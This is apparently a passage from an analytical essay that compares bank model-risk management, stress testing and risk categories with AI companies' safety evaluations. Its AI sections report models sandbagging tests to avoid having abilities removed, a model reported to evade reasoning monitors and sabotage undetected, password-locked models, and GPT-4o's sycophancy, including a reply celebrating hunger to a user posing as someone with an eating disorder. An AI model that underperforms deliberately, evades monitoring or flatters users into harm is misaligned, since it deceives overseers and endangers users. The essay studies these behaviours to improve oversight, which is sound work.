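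In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng compared large banks' reported VaR with their later exceptions. They found that when a bank's equity fell, its exceptions rose substantially in the next quarter, and that the pattern was stronger when the whole financial system was under strain. This could be innocent, since turbulent markets can both reduce a bank's equity and make a model fitted to calmer months perform badly. The economists therefore also examined how banks behaved around the point at which extra exceptions begin to raise the multiplier under the Basel rules. That behaviour supported the view that the banks were trying to save capital.

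*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) makes a neater comparison, using large loans that several banks share. Each bank makes its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default, and since the borrower is the same, the estimates should be similar. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the difference could reach one percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, say from 9% to 12%. If weaker banks simply had worse models, their errors should have gone in both directions.

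The three studies use different countries, risks and methods, and their results agree, so the evidence that capital rules biased banks' estimates is strong. The Basel Committee's withdrawal of the operational-risk models is consistent with this. None of it proves that any particular modeller lied, because a model involves dozens of defensible choices and a bank can get a low risk estimate by making each of them in its own favour.

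### What replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only a complex method; simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, is out |
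| Harm that counts | Any adverse consequence, including damage to reputation | Financial consequences |
| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model | Validators need "sufficient independence"; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
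| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new text also says examiners will not criticise banks for departing from it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps one exception that lets supervisors act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Some of this is sensible. A small bank with two simple credit-scoring models gained little from a full annual review, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks they did not need one. But JPMorgan's experience raises a doubt about the narrower definition of a model. A VaR model is certainly complex, so a formula inside it is probably still covered. But a bank could argue that a spreadsheet that only feeds numbers into the model is simple arithmetic and is not covered, and the guidance no longer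 includes the explicit warning about spreadsheets. It is too early to tell whether banks have cut back on validation.

The agencies left out generative AI because it was new and changing fast, and planned to ask banks how they were using it. In the autumn the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for it. The OCC tells them to look for AI's effects within existing categories such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat AI as a risk category of its own. It suggests tighter controls where a failure would do more damage, even if the technology is simple. By that standard, a basic agent that can start payments may need more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

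### When an AI test stops being informative

An AI company's evaluation is also a model in the sense of SR 11-7. It converts a system's answers to a set of tasks into a score, to estimate something nobody can observe directly, such as whether the system could help build a weapon. The company may have chosen tasks that don't track the danger, or may use a good test for the wrong purpose.

Suppose a human expert completes 80 of the 100 research tasks in a test. If an AI model completes 30, the company can fairly conclude that the model is not yet a substitute for the expert. If the next model completes 97, the test is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one capable model from another. The model might be slightly better than the expert at these tasks but hopeless at a real project, or it might be able to run the laboratory. Another model might be twice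 as capable and score only 98.

Saturation matters because companies mostly use such tests to rule out danger. An easy test works well for weak models, but once a model passes it, the company needs a harder test and must rely on other evidence until it has one.

Anthropic was in this position in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself. Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that neither this model nor any weaker one posed more than a very small risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model.

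METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

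METR had a particular reason to distrust surveys, because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. An engineer may make just as large an error in the other direction, by underestimating the help from a model that does half the work.

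METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. The absence of public reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company whose model had automated its research might not announce it. Still, the review is a good example of a validator rejecting an argument while accepting its conclusion. A company could easily have treated METR's agreement as approval and kept using the same survey.

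The review's influence is less clear. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with its comments, so the criticism had some effect. But the model was already on the market, and METR had no authority to restrict its use.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Unlike saturation, deliberate underperformance by a model makes its test score inaccurate. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., Apollo Research, 2024) found that some models would deliberately score badly. The models received multiplication problems, along with documents about what would happen afterwards. In one version, a good score was in the model's interest. In the other, a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove its ability to do arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right in the first version and 34% in the second, although nobody had asked it to fail.

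The setting was artificial, and the researchers had planted the relevant documents for the model to find. In 2024, researchers could also often catch such a model by reading its written reasoning, where it might spell out its plan.

Monitoring a model's reasoning has become a less reliable check. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of Astra's class could, under adversarial conditions, evade the monitors that read their reasoning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some adversarial tests it strategically underperformed or carried out sabotage without being detected.

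Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so it may be able to evade monitoring only on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on the model's written reasoning.

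A model could also hold back when nobody has told it to hide anything. Suppose a developer gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks, which differ only in whether the description presents the work as research on safety or on capabilities. The model completes 30% of the tasks in the safety version and 40% in the capabilities version:

Relative shortfall = (40 − 30) ÷ 40 = 25%

The gap would suggest that the model's performance depends on the stated purpose of the work, but it wouldn't explain why. If the model didn't mention the gap and its written reasoning looked normal, monitors could easily miss it.

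The same behaviour would matter more in a test of a dangerous ability. If the developer sets a threshold at 50% on such a test, and a model that could score 60% holds back by the same proportion:

Measured score = 60% × (30 ÷ 40) = 45%

The developer would record a score below its threshold. It would also have no reason to look further if its monitors saw nothing unusual.

### Why sandbagging is only a research category

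OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does name this danger, as sandbagging, but only as a research category with no threshold.

The entry test helps explain why, because a tracked category needs an identifiable path from a capability to severe harm, and a model that deliberately underperforms on a test harms nobody directly. The harm comes through another category, when the company releases a model that it wrongly believes can't help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Measurability is a bigger obstacle, because a model that can hide its biology skills during testing can presumably hide its ability to sandbag too.

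These are fair reasons for not giving sandbagging its own threshold, but not for leaving it among the risks that can wait, because the test results in every tracked category depend on the model's honest effort. In banking, SR 11-7 applied to the models behind every kind of risk and didn't make model risk a separate category. An AI company could likewise require evidence, for each tracked category, that the model was really trying, and refuse to count a low score without it.

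### What independent validation would require

Validators of AI tests would need most of what SR 11-7 required. Before running each test, the company should write down what the test stands in for and which result would change the company's mind, and validators would begin with that statement. They would also need the model, including a version without safeguards, and the records of both abandoned and successful runs. Someone other than the product team would have to decide whether the validators keep their contract. METR had the competence for its review, but a validator also needs the standing to delay a release or have a result thrown out.

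The technical checks have rough equivalents too.

| Check on a bank's model | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compare forecasts with outcomes | Compare test results with what the model later does in use | The worst harms are too rare to count |
| Get a second estimate | Let an outside team test the same model with its own methods | The team needs deep access and time |
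| Vary the inputs | Give the model the same task with a different stated purpose | The model may recognise the pair |
| Question the theory | Explain why success in the test implies danger outside it | Nobody can run the real experiment |

Varying the stated purpose looks especially promising because it could expose a gap even if the model's written reasoning showed no sign of one. As in Plosser and Santos's comparison of banks that shared a loan, the thing being measured stays the same, so something else must cause any difference in the result.

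Validators can also use further training to reveal a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They built models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a weaker model. Further training without the password, on just a few good examples of the task, was often enough to restore the full ability. This is encouraging, but the researchers had installed a simple lock in fairly small models. The method might take longer to work on a capable model that underperforms deliberately, and for some dangerous tasks nobody has good examples to train on.

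### The measured system can react

Bankers reacted to the capital rules, but reporting a low chance of default did not make a borrower in Stuttgart any more likely to repay. Economists could later compare the estimate with the true default rate. With AI, the company may make the result look better than it is, as a bank might, and the model may also change its behaviour because it is being measured.

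Correcting the fault can make it harder to see. If a developer found a gap between matched tasks and trained the model until the gap disappeared, the model might have stopped holding back, or it might have learned to recognise matched tasks. The score would be the same either way. A company therefore needs some tests that it never uses in training and that its developers don't see, and it has to replace them once their results have influenced how it builds the next model.

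Validators may also have to use AI to read millions of transcripts or grade long pieces of work. SR 11-7 asked banks to consider model risk in aggregate, because models that share an assumption can fail together. If a company uses one family of models to write its tests, grade the answers and monitor the runs, a single flaw could affect all three, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that the results are correct.

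The possibility of a reaction makes some results more doubtful than others. A model can't fake an ability that it lacks, so a high score on a dangerous task is good evidence of ability unless the model cheated or had seen the answers. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. In tests of conduct, sabotage is informative, but a model may behave well only because it is being tested. The results that companies most want, low dangerous ability and good conduct, therefore need the most checking.

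A safety margin helps a little. If a company wants to act once a model can really do 40% of the tasks in a test, and fears a shortfall of a quarter, as in the example of the matched coding tasks, it could set the trigger lower:

Measured trigger = 40% × (30 ÷ 40) = 30%

But a shortfall on one kind of work may not reliably predict the shortfall on another, so the company can't be sure the margin is wide enough. The Federal Reserve and OCC similarly warned that banks' cautious adjustments may not be cautious if the underlying model is wrong.

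A stricter rule would treat a threshold as reached whenever validators can't show that a low score reflects low ability. Applied literally, it might soon cover every advanced model, because they may all be able to recognise a test. A company should therefore be able to offer other evidence, such as how its model has performed in months of real use. METR's review suggests that someone outside the company should decide whether that evidence is good enough, because Anthropic had thought its own survey was.

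## Finding risks that no category names

Validators can check only what somebody has decided to measure. A company that measures four dangers accurately can still miss a fifth, and good results on the four may make it overconfident. Every list of risk categories therefore needs a procedure for finding risks that aren't on it.

The usual precaution is a residual category, called "other", for risks that fit nowhere else. Operational risk began as one. A residual category lets staff record an odd event without forcing it into the wrong category, but few people build careers in it, so it rarely has a head who can ask for a budget. Its entries may have nothing in common, in which case a total or a trend is meaningless.

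For its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks which operational disruptions a geopolitical crisis might bring. Twenty-eight reported something under "Others", and twelve of them ranked it first. Only cyberattacks and the category for clients, products and business practices received more first-place rankings. The ECB doesn't explain what worried the twelve banks, so they might all have had the same new danger in mind, or twelve unrelated ones.

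### Reverse stress tests

An ordinary stress test estimates the loss from a chosen scenario, such as a recession, while a reverse stress test works backward from a loss to its possible causes. Reverse stress tests are better suited to unlisted risks because nobody has to think of the right scenario beforehand.

British supervisors took up the method after Northern Rock. According to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the FSA thought firms' existing tests were too weak to prevent another such crisis, partly because firms assumed that market disruption would be short. Since December 2010, a rule in the PRA Rulebook has required the firms it covers to test their business plans "to failure". Under the rule, a plan fails when the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can no longer carry on its business, which can happen well before its money runs out. This definition is useful because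 a firm can be close to failure while its capital looks sound. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio still looked healthy shortly before its depositors ran.

In its 2026 exercise, the ECB told banks to suppose that their main capital ratio had fallen by at least three percentage points, and to work out which geopolitical events could do that. Take a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The fall amounts to €3 billion, and if the bank normally earns €1 billion a year, it takes €4 billion of losses to get there. Suppose the bank has lent €40 billion to exporters and loses 40% of every loan that defaults:

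Default rate needed = 4 ÷ (40% × 40) = 25%

The bank then has to ask what could make a quarter of its exporters default within a year. A war that closed a shipping route might do it, or a cyberattack on several ports. Either could be a danger that no department of the bank is responsible for.

The real banks produced a wide range of scenarios. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and others chose escalation in Ukraine or tension around Taiwan. Most of these dangers were already in the newspapers, and the ECB had limited the causes to geopolitics, so the exercise was unlikely to turn up anything wholly new.

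It was better at exposing weak reasoning. Several banks assumed that a large loss of capital would hardly affect their liquidity. Forty per cent of banks planned to sell loan portfolios or other assets, which would be difficult if they all tried at once. Some had to assume extremely severe shocks to reach the target, which could mean either that they were very safe or that their models were barely sensitive to shocks.

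### The 2004 war game

In a scenario workshop, people from different departments or institutions work through an imaginary crisis and decide at each stage what they would do. It can reveal a problem that everyone thought was somebody else's job.

The FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury held such an exercise in 2004. The scenario combined turmoil in mortgage markets with a withdrawal of money by foreign banks, and regulators chose it because they were worried about that kind of funding. The Financial Times reported in 2009 that the exercise had identified Northern Rock as the weak link in British banking and shown how its troubles could spread to HBOS. Calculated Risk's *U.K.: FSA Aware of Northern Rock Risks in 2004* (2009) reproduces the story. According to the version in Dollars & Sense's *Failed Stress Tests...in 2004*, the regulators concluded that they could not force the lenders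 to change.

The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) reports that customers withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days when the crisis came. Britain had no special insolvency procedure to protect a bank's depositors, and no law, even in draft, for taking the bank into public ownership. Northern Rock closed accounts by hand and estimated that repaying everyone would take 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in about a quarter of cases.

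The authorities could have worked on all of these problems during the three years after the exercise. The National Audit Office confirms that in 2004 they found gaps in their ability to deal with a failing institution, and that they did some work on those gaps but did not consider it a priority. In 2006 the FSA put Northern Rock under its lightest supervision. The auditors' account supports the general story, but the claim that Northern Rock was at the centre of the exercise comes from the newspaper.

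So the workshop identified the danger in time, but too little was done about it. British authorities still hold such exercises, including the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), which rehearsed a major infrastructure failure.

### Near misses and emerging-risk registers

Suppose a clerk types 4 million instead of 400,000 and a colleague catches the error before the payment goes out. The bank loses nothing, so its loss database has no entry. A near-miss report still records the error, what caught it, and what would have happened otherwise. If the second check catches 99 errors in 100, the bank will see 99 near misses for every loss, and it can learn from them before the first loss occurs. The main difficulty is persuading clerks to report their own mistakes.

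An emerging-risk register is a list of dangers that might become serious. Each entry needs an owner, a sign to watch for and a review date. Without the date, the register tends to fill with entries that nobody reads.

Supervisors can also issue a public warning. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models*. The board was concerned that AI would let attackers exploit software flaws before banks could fix them, and thought there was not yet a fully effective way to contain the resulting risk. A few weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But most lists of risks already included cyberattacks, so the board had updated the assessment of a known risk rather than identified a new one.

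It is hard to judge how well either method works, because banks generally keep their near-miss reports and registers private. Outsiders therefore hear about the disasters these methods missed but seldom about any they prevented.

### How twelve AI companies scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard.

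| Company | Overall score | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 16% |
| Best company on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% |

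Most of the companies monitor between two and four familiar dangers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left others out. Nine companies scored 0% for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of these companies describes how it would search.

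A few companies did better on monitoring after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for having some process to identify new risks at that stage. Meta also scored 75% for its plan to add what it finds to its risk assessments, though the plan applies only once a model can carry out an entire threat scenario.

OpenAI scored highest for identifying risks, but it had committed to more in its 2023 framework. OpenAI acknowledged there that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream to find and add new ones. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version.

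They acknowledge the study's limits. They graded documents rather than conduct, and gave credit for describing a process whether or not it was a good one. Scoring required judgement, and the benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so low marks may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since the study scored them.

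These limits affect the ranking more than they affect the near-zero scores. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%, but they can fairly easily tell whether a framework describes any search for unknown risks.

### Identification under the EU code and at Google

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign the EU code of practice to assess four specified risks for every covered model. They must also look for other risks that are systemic under the AI Act, meaning that they could cause large-scale harm.

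They first list the risks that the model could pose, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on examples that include public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power, and must also consider serious incidents, near misses and information from monitoring after release. They then analyse the risks and keep those that qualify as systemic. For each one, they write scenarios, estimate probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

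Many risks could drop out at the analysis stage, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users so much that some make terrible decisions. A weaker model can flatter people too, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, even if it affects millions of people.

The code also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours", but as part of evaluating a risk the developer has already identified. A developer could comply by looking for surprising ways its model helps hackers, without looking for anything unrelated to hacking.

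So far, OpenAI's published framework for regulators includes only the four specified categories. This is only weak evidence that the wider search has found nothing, because the code lets developers publish summaries and keep the details for the regulator. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft, Hugging Face warned that focusing heavily on the named risks would leave too few resources for risks with better evidence. The final code partly addresses this by including broader types of risk, but it requires measurable tiers only for the four specified categories.

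The regulator, the EU's AI Office, had a similar problem. The independent experts who led the drafting said it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI and think about what it meant for the office. The staff were capable but constantly busy with urgent deadlines. The experts recommended a separate foresight unit.

Google describes its search for risks in one paragraph. It considers a wide range of risks, using internal taxonomies, its experts and outside research, and has chosen four domains from these. It promises to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains and to update its approach "as appropriate". This commits Google to looking beyond those four, but the paragraph includes no schedule, budget or owner for the search.

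### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked such updates. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons on models that might be at the frontier. Experienced staff talked to each new model to see how it behaved. Finally, a few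 users tried the update, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The automated tests looked good and trial users liked the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI chose the test results and user feedback over the testers' impression and released the update.

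Users in the trial liked the model partly because its training had pushed it towards pleasing them. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI's account has no estimate of how many people the update harmed. The best-known examples come from users who were testing the model. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The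 model might have given a similar reply to somebody who was really ill, but this example doesn't show how often that happened.

On 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These last two changes are more likely to help with the next fault than the sycophancy tests, which cover the one that had just occurred.

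Staff at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's public rules for model behaviour discouraged it. As with the British war game, people had noticed the danger but had no agreed way to turn their concern into a decision.

### A procedure for searching

A company should first appoint an owner for the search, who reports to whoever approves releases and doesn't run any of the listed categories. The owner takes over the residual category and reads every entry, say once a month. When three entries describe much the same risk, the owner names it and adds it to the emerging-risk register.

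The search also needs a reserved share of testing staff and computing power. A tenth would be a reasonable start, though no evidence supports a precise figure. It is important that other teams can't borrow from this reserve in the weeks before a release, when they will most want to.

Some testers should never have seen the company's list of risk categories. A tester who knows that the categories are weapons, hacking and loss of control will probably look for those. A nurse, a teacher or a debt adviser might instead notice how the model treats a frightened person. These testers should use the model for the kind of work they know and describe in their own words anything that bothers them. The owner should compare their notes with the list only afterwards.

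Near misses and a yearly reverse stress test can add to these reports. For the test, the company might ask staff from different teams to imagine that a model passed every test but still harmed 10,000 users, and to work out how. For GPT-4o, one plausible answer would have been that people trusted it with personal decisions and it agreed with them too readily.

The rule for promoting a finding matters most, because both the war game and the GPT-4o testers failed at this point. If two testers independently report the same behaviour, or one reports something that could do severe harm, the owner has five working days to choose among three responses:

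1. Assign the finding to an existing category, whose head has to accept it.
2. Open a provisional category with an owner, a rough test and a review date.
3. Dismiss the finding and write down why.

Until then the release waits, unless a named senior manager signs for going ahead.

Under this rule, the comment that GPT-4o felt "slightly off" would have needed a quick test. Staff could have written 200 conversations in which a user announces a bad decision, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and given them to both versions of the model. Suppose the old version encouraged the user in 30 of them and the new one in 90:

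Old version = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

New version = 90 ÷ 200 = 45%

A gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance, and the test might take a day or two. Sycophancy would then have become a provisional category before the release instead of after it.

Testing before release will still miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, there is only about a 10% chance that it will happen at least once in 10,000 test conversations. With 500 million users who each have one conversation a week, it would happen about 5,000 times a week. The owner therefore also needs complaints and incident reports from after the release, and the authority to have an update withdrawn.

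### Whether the search is worth the effort

Open-ended search takes skilled people away from dangers that everyone agrees are serious and that still need much work. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median score of 6% for their measures against loss of control. An extra tester working on that risk might do more good than one who spends a month on open-ended search. The search will also produce false alarms, which take time to dismiss.

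A company can meet part of this objection by choosing where the reserved tenth comes from. Public benchmarks already include many questions about whether models make things up, and a few more would add little. Taking people from this testing does much less harm than taking them from work on loss of control. The search can also require little extra work. OpenAI's expert testers were already trying every model by hand, and the only thing missing was a duty to follow up on what they noticed.

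It is harder to tell whether a search that finds nothing is working. To test this, a company could train ten odd behaviours into test versions of a model and see how many the searchers detect without being told what to look for. A year with no findings is somewhat reassuring if they detect eight, but means very little if they detect two. The test will probably overstate the searchers' ability, because it includes only behaviours that somebody at the company was able to imagine. Even so, if the searchers catch most of the planted behaviours for two years and find nothing else worth promoting, the company would have a fair reason to cut the share.

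## Deciding who sets the list and how it changes

A company can find a new danger and still do nothing about it if nobody has the authority to change the list of risk categories. Somebody has to decide who holds that authority, and whether all companies share one list or each writes its own. The two decisions affect each other, because a shared list leaves every company with the same gap until whoever controls the list amends it.

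### One test or six

Suppose six AI companies test their models for a certain danger, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. If all six use the same official test, there is a 10% chance that they all miss the danger. If each company writes its own test and the errors are unrelated:

Chance that all six miss it = 0.1⁶ = one in a million

Chance that at least one misses it = 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

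Bank supervisors worry most about all the banks making the same mistake. A healthy bank can take over a failing one, but not if they are all failing, so it helps if banks use different tests. With an engineered pathogen, one company releasing the wrong model is enough to cause the harm, so the 47% matters more. A common test therefore suits AI better than banking, as long as it is at least as good as the tests it replaces.

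The companies could do better still by searching separately and telling one another what they find. The danger would then go unnoticed only if all six missed it. (In practice the companies copy each other's methods and hire from the same pool of people, so the chance of that is well above one in a million.)

### How stress tests changed lending

The Federal Reserve's stress test is the nearest thing in banking to a single official test. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to project every large bank's losses in the same imaginary recession. Since 2020 the result has also fed directly into each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's common equity ratio falls from 12.0% to 8.5% in the test, then, leaving out dividends and the surcharge on the very largest banks:

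Requirement = 4.5% + (12.0% − 8.5%) = 8.0%

A loan that the models treat harshly therefore costs the bank more capital, whatever the bank itself thinks of the borrower.

Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests*, compared loans from tested banks with loans from other banks, before and after testing began. The tested banks cut lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. The economists found no support for the opposite possibility, that tested banks would take more risk because they expected the government to back them.

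Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business credit from riskier places to safer ones. They mostly raised interest rates in places where they had branches and mostly pulled out of places where they had none. Total credit did not fall, because small banks outside the tests took over much of the business.

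Neither study shows that the tests did harm, since they were meant to make banks more careful. *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, by Bräuning and Fillat (2019) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, has a more worrying result. It found that the largest banks' loan portfolios had grown more alike since 2011, and that banks that did poorly on the tests tended to move towards the portfolios of banks that did well. Each bank became more diversified, but in much the same way as the others. The largest banks also faced new liquidity rules and capital surcharges in those years, which may explain part of the convergence.

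If banks hold similar loans because one test rewards them, a mistake in the test affects them all. In February 2023, a month before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published that year's severe scenario, in which short-term interest rates fell almost to zero. Every bank that took the test was preparing for a scenario in which its old bonds would gain value. The Federal Reserve has since run extra "exploratory" scenarios, including one with rising rates, without using the results to set capital requirements. This is a sensible compromise, although it makes the results easier to ignore.

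### Should the firms see the test?

For years the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms but did not publish them in full. Suppose its models project that hotel loans would lose 5% in a recession and restaurant loans 8%, when both would really lose 8%. A bank that can read the models moves $10 billion from restaurants to hotels:

Reduction in projected losses = (8% − 5%) × 10 billion = $300 million

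Reduction in real losses = 0

If other banks do the same, they all end up with too many hotel loans. Banks might also copy the official models instead of building their own. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 2013 of such a "model monoculture".

The banks reply, reasonably, that the test sets a binding requirement and they can't challenge a formula they can't read. Publishing the formula would also let outsiders find the mistake about hotels. In December 2024 several banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it had to submit its models and scenarios for public comment. The Fed had announced the day before that it planned to disclose more.

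In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models and seek comments before making material changes to them. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal, arguing that it would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve finalized that year's scenarios but kept banks' existing stress-test requirements in place until 2027 so it could consider public comments on the models before using new results.

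Full publication has one discouraging precedent. The agency that supervised the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote its stress test into a public regulation in 2001. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the agency never re-estimated its model of mortgage defaults with new data while the rule was in force, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The agency still called both companies adequately capitalised in July 2008, and the government took control of them that September. The model was slow to change because it was part of a regulation, though publishing it didn't make it wrong.

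A similar dispute has arisen over the federal government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI models, which the government went through with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August 2026 but did not publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' fear that officials may be deciding who gets a head start. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release the framework. This secrecy is harder to defend than the Federal Reserve's, because only some competitors have seen the framework.

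A supervisor can publish the risk categories, the reasons for them, the general method and last year's questions, while keeping this year's questions private. AI supervisors have an extra reason to withhold current questions, because published questions can end up in a model's training data and invalidate the test.

### What a common list is good for

The first US stress test, in 2009, covered 19 banks and found that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Investors could believe the results and compare banks partly because the Federal Reserve had applied the same scenario to all of them. If each bank had chosen its own scenario, a good result might only have meant that the scenario was mild.

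AI companies currently use different baselines in their thresholds for automated AI research, so a reader can't tell which company's model is closest to the danger. A common list would allow that comparison and set a minimum for what companies must measure. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list, no rule required it to keep measuring persuasion.

Some companies now keep two lists, one of their own and one for regulators. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI, tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision not to do this and considers the separation at OpenAI and Anthropic unnecessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that one document covering every legal obligation would lose its focus on the worst risks. That is reasonable, but staff may come to treat the regulators' list as paperwork, which would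 leave the common minimum with little value.

The best arrangement is probably a short common list of risks that every company tests for in a comparable way, with each company adding risks of its own and reporting serious findings to the others. The common list should be short because all companies will share its gaps.

### How American agencies removed reputation risk

Reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank, was one of the nine categories on the OCC's 1996 list. The OCC announced on 20 March 2025 that its examiners would stop assessing it, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In August the President issued an executive order directing the federal banking agencies to remove the concept from their guidance. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a binding rule in October and adopted it in 2026. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar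 rule in February 2026.

The rule bars the two agencies from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk. It also bars them from pressing a bank to close accounts because of a customer's political or religious views or lawful but unpopular business. Examiners can't avoid the ban by giving the risk another name. Banks may still manage their own reputations as they see fit.

The agencies objected mainly that the category was subjective. Two examiners could reach opposite conclusions about the same customer, and neither had any special skill at predicting public opinion. The agencies also argued that when bad publicity damages a bank, it usually does so through channels such as credit, market or operational risk, which examiners already cover.

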